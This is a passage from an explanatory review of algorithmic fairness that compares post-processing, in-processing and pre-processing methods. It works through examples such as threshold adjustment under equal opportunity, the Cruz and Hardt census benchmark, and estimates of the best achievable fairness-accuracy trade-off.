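2. The people in B who gain places are the m just below it. Their average probability is t − m / (2n_B).
3. Each exchange therefore loses m / (2n_A) + m / (2n_B) correct selections on average. Multiplying by the m exchanges gives a total expected loss of

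½ · m² · (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

With 2,000 people per unit of probability in each group, moving m places loses m² / 2,000 correct selections. Moving 25 places loses about 0.3, and moving 100 loses 5, which is one percentage point of precision in a programme with 500 places.

Closing even a wide gap may require moving fewer than 100 places. In a hypothetical programme like Johnson County's, 290 of the 500 people selected would return to jail, 174 from group A and 116 from group B. If each group has the same total number of people who would return, A's true positive rate is 50% higher than B's. With a cut-off at 50% and the same 2,000 people per unit, moving 58 places from A to B gives each group about 144 correct selections. The programme loses 1.7 correct selections overall, and its precision falls from 58.0% to 57.7%.

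The height of the cut-off determines how many positives move with each place. At a cut-off of 25%, the programme would have to move twice as many places to close the same gap, and would lose four times as many correct selections. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that their losses were so small because their programmes selected only people at high risk, so moving a few places was enough. They expect larger losses in programmes that have enough places to go further down the list.

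The formula fails when few people in one group are near the cut-off. If n_B is 200 instead of 2,000, moving 100 places means lowering B's cut-off by 50 percentage points, and the loss rises from 5 correct selections to 27.5. The lender with 200 applicants was an extreme case, because nobody had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and every changed decision lost 0.6 correct decisions. The formula also assumes that people are spread evenly on either side of the cut-off, which becomes less realistic as more places move.

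Miscalibration can matter even when only a few places move. If people in B at the cut-off are 10 percentage points less likely to have the outcome than people in A with the same score, each place moved from A to B loses a further 0.1 correct selections on average. Moving 25 places then loses 2.8 correct selections instead of 0.3. If the score underrates B by the same amount, moving those 25 places gains about 2.2 correct selections. Separate cut-offs on the hospital's cost score found more ill patients for the same reason.

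### How strong the evidence is

A non-significant difference does not rule out a small loss, because a test like this could easily miss one. In the example with 58 moves, the expected loss is 1.7 correct selections. But the 58 people who lose places and the 58 who gain them each have about an even chance of returning to jail, so luck alone makes the result vary by about five people from one period to the next. Averaging over ten independent periods reduces this variation to about 1.7 people, which is as large as the loss itself, so a loss of that size would usually be non-significant.

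The real test periods were not fully independent either. Johnson County's cohorts were four months apart, but the outcome covered 12 months, so the same jail booking could count in several cohorts. The dropout study had only five periods. It would have been better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then test whether the data ruled out a larger one.

The size of the measured changes is better evidence than the p-values. The change is at most one percentage point in all four programmes, which is small, as the formula predicts for a well-calibrated score with many people near the cut-off. Whether a change of that size is negligible depends on the programme, since one point in El Salvador is 100 students a year.

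Precision was a demanding measure to choose. When the number of places is fixed, the number of correct selections determines precision, the overall true positive rate and accuracy, but accuracy hardly changes if the programme is small. Goethals and colleagues point out that the number of people replaced limits the loss of accuracy. Each replacement can make at most two correct decisions wrong, by leaving out someone who needed help and selecting someone who did not. A programme that selects 1% of people can therefore lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, even if its precision falls to zero.

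But precision counts all correct selections as equal. It does not measure whether outreach keeps people out of jail, or whether it helps some people more than others. It also does not show who loses a place. In the example, 58 people in group A lose theirs, and about 30 of them would have returned to jail. The larger losses estimated for bail came from other fairness criteria and were measured by the rise in violent crime, not by precision.

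Goethals and colleagues tested the finding on six public datasets, selecting from 1% to 100% of people. On average, requiring equal opportunity lowered precision by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, and requiring demographic parity lowered it by 0.1 to 6.9. In four of the six datasets, the losses were largest when few people could be selected, the opposite of what Rodolfa and colleagues expected. Losses at low selection rates were negligible only if the model was good and the base rate was much higher than the share selected.

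At least two of the four programmes could reach only a small part of a large need. El Salvador could help about 3% of students, while 25% dropped out, and San Jose could inspect about 11% of its properties, while 43% had violations. The results are good evidence about programmes like these, but weaker evidence about programmes with about as many places as people who need them.

### Other ways to close the gap

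Lamba and colleagues compared several debiasing methods on the same four problems. Only the methods that set a separate number of places for each group consistently removed the gaps, with almost no loss of precision.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaving group membership out of the model | Narrowed the gap in two programmes, made no difference in housing and slightly widened it in Johnson County |
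| Resampling the training data | Helped in some programmes but not others, with no clear pattern |
| Adding a fairness constraint to training | Narrowed the gap slightly in three programmes and widened it in the dropout data |
| Choosing the fairest of many trained models | Cost nearly half the precision in crowdfunding, and did not narrow the gap in housing |
| Separate numbers of places for each group | Removed most or all of the gap in every programme |

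The comparison favours the winning method, because it was the only one designed to equalise true positive rates for a fixed number of places. The constraint in training equalises them at the model's default cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. A programme with few places has to use a much stricter cut-off, where the constraint does not guarantee equal rates. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a general criticism of constrained training. The result still gives an agency with a fixed number of places a practical reason to adjust the finished score.

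The agency must also be allowed to treat the groups differently. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, designed a method with one cut-off for everyone, because American law restricts separate cut-offs in hiring and lending. The method chooses a cut-off by weighing missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates, then raises it if it would select too many people. In more than 80% of the settings they tried, the number of places alone determined the cut-off. When a single cut-off has to fill a fixed number of places, there is nothing left to adjust, so the weight on fairness makes no difference.

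### When one group is much harder to predict

In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that equal opportunity can destroy almost all of a programme's value if the score predicts well for one group and poorly for another. In an invented example, a programme has 100 places, and groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 need help. The score identifies exactly who needs help in A but gives everyone in B a 10% chance of needing it.

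Without a constraint, all 100 places go to people in A who need them. Equal opportunity requires the same number of correct selections in each group, and each correct selection in B takes ten places. The programme therefore gives about 91 places to B and 9 to A, and makes only about 18 correct selections. If each group had 10,000 people, of whom still only 100 needed help, the programme would make only about two.

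Demographic parity loses much less here. It gives each group 50 places and makes 50 + 5 = 55 correct selections. For credit scores, by contrast, demographic parity was the criterion that lost more. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that when base rates are equal and the score finds more high-risk people in one group, equal opportunity gives the other group at least as large a share of places as demographic parity does.

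They propose two criteria that limit the loss:

- **Proportional fairness** maximises the product of the groups' correct selections if the groups are the same size. (For other sizes, it gives larger groups more weight.) A programme cannot neglect either group, because the product would then be close to zero, but it also gains by using places where they do the most good. With two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, it makes at least half as many correct selections as the best unconstrained rule.
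- **Achievable equal opportunity** compares each group's correct selections with the number it would have if it received every place. Each group must get the same fraction of that number. With two groups, this too guarantees at least half of the best possible total, and with m groups it guarantees at least 1/m.

In the example, both criteria give each group 50 places. Group A would have 100 correct selections if it received every place, and group B would have 10, so A's 50 correct selections and B's 5 are each half of the group's maximum. A guarantee of half still allows a very large loss, but equal opportunity offers no guarantee.

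Bachmat and Livni Navon also simulated less extreme cases. In one, there were places for 1% of people, and the score varied much more in one group than in the other. Equal opportunity reduced the number of correct selections by about 31%, and proportional fairness reduced it by about 19%. In another simulation, with places for 15%, a criterion that equalises each group's correct selections per member reduced the total by about 8%, and proportional fairness reduced it by about 4%. The second simulation also used different distributions of scores, so the extra places do not fully explain the smaller reductions.

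## Census data benchmark: which debiasing method loses least accuracy

In the four public programmes, giving each group its own number of places worked better than changing the training, but the test favoured that method. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) made a broader comparison using American census records. Hundreds of papers had presented more complicated methods as improvements on the post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to check these claims and found no method that clearly beat post-processing.

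### Twenty combinations of model and method

The main data come from the 2018 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The five prediction tasks are income (1.6 million records), commuting time (1.4 million), public health insurance (1.1 million), moving house (0.6 million) and employment (2.3 million). The groups are white, Black, Asian and "other", the four largest racial categories in the data.

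Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods wherever the software allowed it. The models were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Fairness method | How it works | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the data to hide group membership | 4 |
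| Correlation remover | Removes the correlation between group and other characteristics | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Retrains the model many times with different weights on errors | 4 |
| Grid search | Tries a fixed set of such weights | 3 |
| FairGBM | Adds a fairness constraint to gradient boosting | 1 |

The first two fairness methods are pre-processing and the other three are in-processing. For each of the 20 combinations, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per task, because settings alone can greatly affect a model's fairness. They ran all five tasks again using only the data on white and Black people, and added a sixth dataset, a survey of medical expenses with 49,075 records. The 11 rounds produced 11,000 models.

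They left out two popular datasets on purpose. COMPAS has faults such as the one Barenstein found, and the German Credit data contain only 1,000 records from the 1970s, with coding errors that make it impossible to tell men from women reliably.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many earlier papers compared methods at different levels of strictness. Developers usually apply post-processing until error rates are exactly equal, while most pre-processing and in-processing methods leave a gap. For the lender with 200 applicants, exact equalised odds reduced accuracy from 80% to 73.2%. If the lender tolerates a gap of ten percentage points in each error rate, it only has to reject 12.5 high scorers in group A on average, and accuracy is 76.25%. A training method that left a ten-point gap and reached 75% would look better than exact post-processing, even though post-processing with the same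 tolerance is more accurate.

Other papers compared methods built on different models. If a fair neural network beats a post-processed logistic regression, the reason may be that the neural network predicts better. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with a step they call unprocessing. They keep the scores of the fairness-trained model but choose a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the training had raised one group's scores without reordering its members, the new thresholds undo the change. Unprocessing gives an unconstrained version of the same model, which researchers can compare directly with any other unconstrained model.

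Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 30-point gap in error rates, and a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a 5-point gap, so neither is better on both counts. After unprocessing, the fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a 25-point gap, so the ordinary model has the better scores. If Cruz and Hardt are right, post-processing the ordinary model to a 5-point gap will leave it at least 78% accurate.

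### Finding thresholds for approximate equality

With a tolerance, the groups no longer have to share one point on the ROC diagram, which makes the search for thresholds harder. Cruz and Hardt wrote this search as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

For each group g, the program chooses a false positive rate F_g and a true positive rate T_g inside the convex hull of that group's ROC curve. The overall rates F and T are averages of the groups' rates, with each group weighted by its share of the people with that outcome. If b is the base rate of the whole population, the program minimises

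(cost of a false positive) · (1 − b) · F + (cost of a false negative) · b · (1 − T),

subject to the condition that no two groups differ by more than r in either rate. Setting r to 0 gives exact equalised odds, and removing the limit gives unprocessing.

A small tolerance can also make random decisions unnecessary. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, exact equality required them in some groups, but a tolerance of five percentage points did not.

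### The most accurate model, with adjusted thresholds

For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, regardless of fairness. They then set its thresholds for a range of fairness tolerances, one percentage point apart, and tested the results on data they had not used for training or selection. On every dataset and at every level of fairness, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The best models' accuracy ranged from 71.3% for commuting time to 83.1% for employment.

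Learned fair representations did worst. It could narrow the gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. The other pre-processing method also gave poor trade-offs. Logistic regression, with or without a fairness method, never came close to the best results. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best among the fairness methods. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary gradient boosting, while the linear program usually took a few seconds.

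The most accurate model used gradient boosting in all five census tasks, but in three of them Cruz and Hardt had trained it with a fairness method: the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for moving house. They suggest that some fairness methods produce more accurate models because they use more computing time. A developer looking for the best starting score therefore has reason to try these methods too, and can then use thresholds to make the fairness adjustment.

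On the income data, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models after unprocessing gave them new thresholds. The fairness training had mostly shifted the groups' scores relative to each other. Adjusting thresholds can achieve the same effect with less computation and better control over the size of the remaining gap.

The theorem by Hardt and colleagues predicts this when a score is close to Bayes-optimal, and gradient boosting probably comes close on millions of records with few characteristics. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The medical survey was small and had wide margins of error, so the experiments could have missed a better method. The rounds with two racial groups were too easy, because the most accurate model had a gap below ten percentage points on four of the five tasks before any adjustment. On two tasks, the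 gap was below one point.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text, and only equalised odds. Their method requires data on each person's group at the time of the decision. They could also choose only from fairness methods with ready-made software, which most published methods lack.

### When the score has lost the information that fairness needs

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical example in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss, although a fair and accurate rule exists.

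Suppose half of a lender's applicants repay. Of those who repay, 95% belong to group A, and of those who default, 95% belong to group B. A credit check correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay 90% of the time, whatever their group. When the check and group membership give different predictions, group membership is more often right. The most accurate rule therefore approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, regardless of the credit check. It is 95% accurate and violates equalised odds completely.

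Now the lender tries to correct this rule afterwards, knowing only each applicant's group and the original decision. Everyone within each group received the same decision, so the lender can satisfy equalised odds only by approving the same share of each group at random, which is 50% accurate. Approving everyone who passed the credit check would have satisfied equalised odds with 90% accuracy.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, reply that this version gives post-processing only yes-or-no decisions to work with, when most models produce a score. The reply works for this version. The true probabilities of repaying are:

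| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group B | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A threshold of 80% for A and 20% for B approves exactly the people who passed, so post-processing recovers the 90% rule.

But the reply does not address another version of the example from Woodworth and colleagues. Suppose the lender's model may use only one characteristic, perhaps because the lender wants a very simple scorecard. Training for accuracy picks group membership, so the score is 95% for everyone in A and 5% for everyone in B. No threshold can recover the result of the credit check, because the score does not depend on it. Post-processing can then give only a constant prediction, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Training with a fairness constraint would have picked the credit check instead, with an error of 0.09.

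*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* draws too broad a conclusion when it cites this work as proof that post-processing cannot reach the best accuracy under equalised odds. Post-processing fails in this work because the starting model discarded useful information. Cruz and Hardt found no failure of this kind among their 11,000 models, but they started from the most accurate of 1,000 candidates, which makes one unlikely. The risk is greater for an organisation that has to use a simple scorecard.

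Woodworth and colleagues recommend a fairness constraint during training, followed by a correction on fresh data. They also show why small datasets make poor tests. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 5% of people, their guarantee requires about 830,000 records to tell, with 95% confidence, a perfectly fair rule from one with a five-point gap. The guarantee is cautious, and fewer records will often be enough, but many fairness papers use datasets of a few thousand.

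### Tests from 2025 and 2026

After the census benchmark, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the older view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off, because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. Recent experiments give this view mixed support.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) provides the closest confirmation. It applies techniques designed for training to a finished model's predictions instead, and the results match the originals almost exactly. An in-processing method can apparently be split into one step that fits the outcome and another that needs only the fairness constraint and the finished predictions. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessed models also support this conclusion.

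Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested the methods on artificial records generated from real ones, with enough noise added to protect privacy by ensuring that no single person's data can change the result much. This noise can harm predictions for small groups most. On four datasets, including the census income data for Utah, two post-processing methods tended to give the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness: the equalised odds method of Hardt and colleagues, and reject option classification, which reverses the least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Reweighting the training data reliably narrowed the gaps between groups but often lowered accuracy. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy high but narrowed the gaps less.

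*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports the opposite on Adult, an older and smaller set of census income records. A fairness penalty during training reached 83.3% accuracy, while post-processing reached only 80.3%. Both methods left a gap in error rates of just over two percentage points, so strictness cannot explain the difference in accuracy, but unequal base models might. The penalised model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the post-processed model. This suggests that the post-processed model started from a worse score, although post-processing can itself lower this figure, especially if it uses lotteries. Unprocessing both models would show which explanation is right.

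Pre-processing has continued to do worse. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proposes a new pre-processing method and still finds that in-processing gives better trade-offs. It argues for pre-processing because an organisation that publishes data can adjust them once, and every later user benefits without knowing anything about fairness methods.

Combining methods seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under a fairness constraint until the gap fell to a set level, then reduced it further by post-processing. On census income data and Brazilian exam results, the combination generally did better than one of the two methods alone and worse than the other. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, conclude that combinations can improve on single methods in credit scoring. But their evidence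 comes from simulations and from the German Credit data, which Cruz and Hardt had rejected as too small and unreliable.

### Deciding without knowing the group

Lenders and employers often do not know an applicant's race or are not allowed to use it. They then cannot apply a different threshold to each group, but the rest of the applicant's record may still indicate which group the applicant probably belongs to. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, worked out the best way to use this information.

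Their method starts from the most accurate decisions and reverses some of them. Each reversal lowers expected accuracy by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the original decision is correct. It also changes the gap between the groups. For demographic parity, reversing the approval of someone with record x narrows the gap in proportion to

P(A | x) / P(A) − P(B | x) / P(B),

where A is the group with the higher approval rate, P(A) is its share of the population and P(A | x) is the probability that this person belongs to it. For a rejected person the sign is reversed. Dividing the effect on the gap by the loss of accuracy gives the person's bias score. The method reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores until the gap is small enough.

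Here are three approved applicants, in a population where each group makes up half:

| Probability of repaying | Probability of belonging to A | Effect on the gap | Loss of accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The lender would start by rejecting the first applicant, since that narrows the gap a lot and loses little accuracy. Equalised odds needs two bias scores per person, one for each outcome, and the method uses a weighted sum of the two to determine whether to reverse the decision. If the lender knows everyone's group for certain, the method is the same as using ordinary group-specific thresholds.

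Chen and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. One task was to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive", with equal error rates for men and women. Without a constraint, accuracy was 81.9% and the gap in error rates was 23.8 percentage points. Using bias scores reduced the gap to 2.2 points, with an accuracy of 80.1%. Hardt and colleagues' method, which uses group-specific thresholds, left a gap of 3.8 points and reached only 71.7% accuracy. But a photograph usually reveals whether someone is a man or a woman, so the two methods should give nearly the same results. The difference may therefore come from the scores or from how the researchers applied the older method, and may not be strong evidence against group-specific thresholds on images.

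The bias scores depend on good estimates of both the outcome and the group. On COMPAS, with about 5,300 defendants, accuracy fell sharply as the gap narrowed, and gaps in new data were often larger than intended. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adapts the method to student risk scores, where the group has to be estimated from the score alone. The rule is also legally doubtful because it treats people differently according to their probable race, even though it does not require anyone's race as an input.

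Language models can supply both estimates. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used four of them, including GPT-4o, to predict incomes in the census data and outcomes in four other datasets. They asked the model whether a person earned more than $50,000, then which race the person was likely to be if the answer was yes, and again if it was no. They calculated the chance of every combination of race and income from the probabilities the model gave to each answer. These figures can be badly off and can depend on the wording of the question, so the researchers recalibrated them on people whose race and income they knew. They then used the corrected figures as inputs to a standard fairness method.

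This approach gave good trade-offs on all five datasets. When training examples were scarce, it beat fair classifiers trained on the original characteristics or on the language model's internal representations. This does not conflict with Cruz and Hardt's result, because their models had hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. The approach also works with commercial models that customers cannot retrain, as long as the company reveals the probabilities. If it does not, the user can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Telling a language model to treat groups equally is easier, but the effect is inconsistent and depends on the wording.

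### Demographic parity, few changes and adjustable strictness

For demographic parity with known groups, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic developed a method that uses a lottery near each group's threshold. As in the example with 200 applicants, the lottery is needed because many people may share a score, and a fixed cut-off can only accept or reject them all. The probability of approval rises from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of scores. They prove that the resulting rule is "near-optimal" in the sense that it approaches the best fair rule if the original score approaches the true probability and the band narrows slowly enough as the data grow. With a million records, their bound still allows an error rate 96 percentage points above the best one, even for a perfect score, so it guarantees nothing in practice. In the experiments, which are better evidence, the method beat earlier post-processing methods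 and performed about as well as exponentiated gradient.

Some organisations care about how many decisions change. An insurer may have had experts check its prices and may not want to upset customers by altering many of them. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, designed a method for such cases. A neural network gives each person a factor r, and the new score is

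σ(r · logit(old score)),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and σ turns it back into a probability. A factor of 1 leaves the score as it was. With a cut-off of 50%, a positive factor moves the score but never changes the decision, while a factor of −1 turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4. Training penalises factors far from 1. It also uses a second network that tries to guess each person's group from the new scores, and rewards the first network when the guesses are wrong.

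In tests on the law student and COMPAS datasets, the method changed fewer decisions than its rivals at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. It does not use group membership at decision time, but the best method that did had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on both datasets. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested only demographic parity.

A company may also need to change how strict its fairness constraint is later, for instance if a regulator tightens its guidelines. This is easy with thresholds, while most in-processing methods require retraining. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* combines the two approaches by training a model for later threshold adjustment. At the strictest setting, some people get a decision that is probably wrong. Loosening the constraint corrects these decisions, starting with those near the strict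 cut-off, which are the most likely to be wrong. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if many people have scores close to that cut-off, so the training moves scores towards it.

The researchers measured each method by the area its accuracy and fairness results covered, where a larger area is better. The new method raised this area from 0.73 to 0.82 on the celebrity photographs compared with ordinary post-processing for demographic parity. On the Adult data it rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, well within the variation between runs. This fits Cruz and Hardt's result that ordinary thresholds are hard to beat on tabular census data, though special training may help with images. FairBiNN, an in-processing method that needs a new model for every level of strictness, covered a larger area on two of the four datasets and a smaller one on the other two.

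### Why a score is not enough for a ranking

A search engine or recruitment site ranks people rather than just accepting or rejecting them, and those near the top get most of the attention. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that sorting people by a score cannot always achieve the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, even if the score accounts for group membership and is based on unlimited data.

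Suppose a recruiter sees a ranked list of four equally good candidates, two from group A and two from group B. One common formula gives the first place an attention of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.39 and the fourth 0.33. Every order is equally useful to the recruiter because the candidates are equally good, but some orders are fairer than others.

| Order | Average attention for A | Average attention for B | Gap |
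|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The last order is the fairest, but no fixed score can produce it. The two candidates from A are identical apart from their names, so they get the same score and end up next to each other. Adding random noise to the scores sometimes produces the fairest order and sometimes a worse one. Singh and colleagues prove that random scores are also not enough in general. A ranking's usefulness is the sum of each candidate's separate contribution, but its fairness depends on who else is on the list.

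The alternative is to predict only how good each candidate is, and build the order afterwards. A greedy method fills the list from the top, at each place comparing the best remaining candidate from each group and picking the one that gives the better trade-off so far. This can fail because a choice that looks good at the second place may make a fair list impossible by the eighth. Beam search keeps several partial lists and drops the worst at each step. In simulated lists of eight, beam search with four partial lists came close to the best possible order, which the researchers found by trying every order. Scores trained for both fairness and usefulness did considerably worse. On lists of ten people from the COMPAS data, beam search did at least as well as the trained scores at most settings, but its advantage disappeared when only usefulness counted.

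The proof applies to fairness measured by the attention each group gets. Some researchers instead define a fair ranking by the score itself, for example by requiring that the score reveal little about a person's group. A well-chosen score alone may satisfy that kind of definition.

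## Estimating the best trade-off that any model could reach

Cruz and Hardt drew their curves of accuracy against fairness by moving the thresholds of one trained model. The fairness constraint lowers accuracy on such a curve however good the model is, and a poor model lowers it further. For the lender with 200 applicants, no rule that satisfies demographic parity can be more than 71% accurate. If a trained model that satisfies it is only 68% accurate, nine points of the shortfall from 80% are due to the constraint and three to the model. A real lender would have to estimate the 71% figure.

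### Limits in the data and shortcomings of the model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) name the two losses in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data and would remain even with unlimited records and the best possible model. Epistemic discrimination comes from the developer's choices, and the researchers measure it as the distance between a model's results and the frontier. The two need different remedies. Collecting missing information helps more than a new algorithm when the files on one group have more blanks, but more records will not help if the model is too simple to describe one group.

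Trained models can only approach the frontier from below, because a better rule may always exist. Wang and colleagues approach it from above, in four steps:

1. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, four numbers determine a rule's accuracy and fairness: each group's true positive rate and false positive rate.
2. A computer finds the four rates that give the highest accuracy within the fairness limit. If it stopped here, the answer would be close to 100%, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds.
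3. The computer then checks whether any rule could produce those rates from the available records. This check uses a theorem on comparing sources of information that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. Decisions based on the records cannot reveal more about people's groups and outcomes than the records do. If the records were unrelated to both, for example, all four rates would have to be equal.
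4. If the rates fail the check, the computer adds the condition they violate most and returns to step 2.

Each round removes only impossible rates, so the estimate falls towards the frontier without dropping below it, as long as the underlying probabilities are accurate.

On the Adult and COMPAS data, the curves from exponentiated gradient and a post-processing method called FairProjection came very close to this upper limit. The true frontier lies between those curves and the limit, so these methods had little left to gain. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that counted nearly 400 fairness methods, and conclude that inventing more of them for clean data brings diminishing returns. But they trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so the result shows what the methods can do with unlimited data. The methods may do worse on new people.

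Better algorithms could not make up for missing data. Wang and colleagues erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the information about women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10% of the information about the other group in each dataset, then filled each blank with the most common value. The frontier fell as the blanks increased, because equalised odds ties everyone's results to those of the group hardest to predict.

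### A frontier from soft labels

A soft label is a probability, such as an 80% chance of repaying, used in place of a yes-or-no outcome. Soft labels make it possible to calculate the lowest error rate any model could reach. Yes-or-no outcomes do not show this minimum, because if one model is wrong about 20% of applicants, a better one might be wrong about only 10%. The best decision about someone with probability c is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, and the lowest possible error rate is the average of these error probabilities. For each of the lender's 200 applicants the error probability is 0.2, so no rule based on the same information can be more than 80% accurate.

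*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* extends this idea to fair rules. The method needs only each person's soft label and group. It looks for the rule that minimises

error rate + λ · gap,

where the gap is the rate in the favoured group A minus the rate in group B, and λ sets the weight on fairness. For any λ, the best rule has one threshold for each group. Let s be a group's share of the population, and let q be the share of the population who belong to that group and have the positive outcome.

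| Criterion | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ / (2s) | 1/2 − λ / (2s) |
| Equal opportunity | 1 / (2 − λ/q) | 1 / (2 + λ/q) |

In the lender's case, s is 0.5 for both groups, so λ equals the 0.3 by which demographic parity moves each threshold. For equal opportunity, q is 50/200 = 0.25 in group A, and A's threshold reaches 0.8 when λ is 0.1875.

For demographic parity, the search for λ never needs to go above the larger group's share of the population. At λ = 0.5, the lender would reject everyone in A and approve everyone in B, which reverses the gap. Raising λ never widens A's lead, so the method can use bisection, repeatedly trying the middle of the range and keeping the half that contains the answer. For the lender, λ = 0.25 leaves the gap unchanged and 0.375 reverses it, so the search converges to 0.3. The lender still needs a lottery at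 0.3, which the theory avoids by assuming that probabilities vary continuously.

The researchers use one part of the data to set the thresholds and another to measure the error rate and the gap. They prove that, for any fixed λ, the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows. Their bound guarantees an estimate within one percentage point of the true error rate, with 95% confidence, if the measuring part has about 860,000 soft labels. For an estimate within five percentage points, it requires about 34,000. The bound is cautious, so smaller samples may be enough. The part that sets the thresholds must be larger when λ is larger or when many people have similar probabilities, because a slightly wrong threshold then changes many decisions.

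However, the guarantee does not fully cover the bisection search, because it applies to values of λ chosen in advance, and each value in the search depends on the data. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed grid of values would solve this problem but take more computation.

They tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images with probabilities taken from several people's labels, and on the Adult dataset, with probabilities estimated by logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, their estimated frontier had lower error than exponentiated gradient and two other recent methods, OxonFair and Fairret, and it varied least between runs. Many of the other methods did not reach the lowest possible error even without a fairness constraint, so part of the error that seemed to come from enforcing fairness came from the model.

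One estimator, MIFPO, gave even lower error for demographic parity in almost every case. The researchers explain that it calculates a limit that may be lower than any real rule can reach. This explanation is convincing for the artificial data, where the exact probabilities are known, but harder to judge on Adult, where both curves depend on the logistic regression. If that model gives a 90% chance to people whose true chance is 80%, the estimated error is 10%, when even the best decisions would produce 20%. An overconfident model therefore makes every real method look worse than it is. A calibrated model that ignores useful information has the opposite effect, because a better model could beat the estimated frontier.

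### Other utilities and ideas of justice

Wilms and Heitz trace the frontier by trying pairs of thresholds. Their May 2026 paper lets the decision maker replace accuracy with any utility. It also measures the benefit to the people affected, which can depend on both the decision and the outcome. A fairness score compares the groups' average benefits. It can measure equality, the benefit of the worst-off group (following John Rawls), or whether every group reaches a minimum. It can also give extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

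Every rule on the frontier selects people above or below a threshold in each group, so a computer can try all the combinations on a fine grid and discard every rule that another one beats. With a thousand thresholds per group, and the choice of selecting above or below each one, there are four million combinations. The calculation needs only the distribution of probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's probability.

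One example shows why some of these rules select people below a threshold. A treatment gives a sick patient a benefit of 1 and a healthy one a loss of 1, because of side effects. The hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. For a patient with probability p of being sick, the expected gains are

2p − 1 for the patient and 1.5p − 0.5 for the hospital.

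Suppose the hospital must lower the better-off group's average benefit to match the other group's. If it refuses a patient with a 90% chance of being sick, the group's total benefit falls by 0.8 and the hospital loses 0.85. If it treats a patient with a 10% chance, the benefit falls by the same amount but the hospital loses only 0.35. The hospital therefore starts by treating patients who are probably healthy. If it is treating everyone in the group and the benefit must still fall, it refuses the patients most likely to be sick first, because it loses the least per unit of benefit removed that way.

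In Wilms and Heitz's artificial population, every rule on the frontier with a gap in average benefit below 0.18 treats one group's least sick patients first. This is an extreme form of levelling down. A fairness score based on the worst-off group's benefit would give the hospital no reason to do this, because harming the better-off group does not help anyone else.

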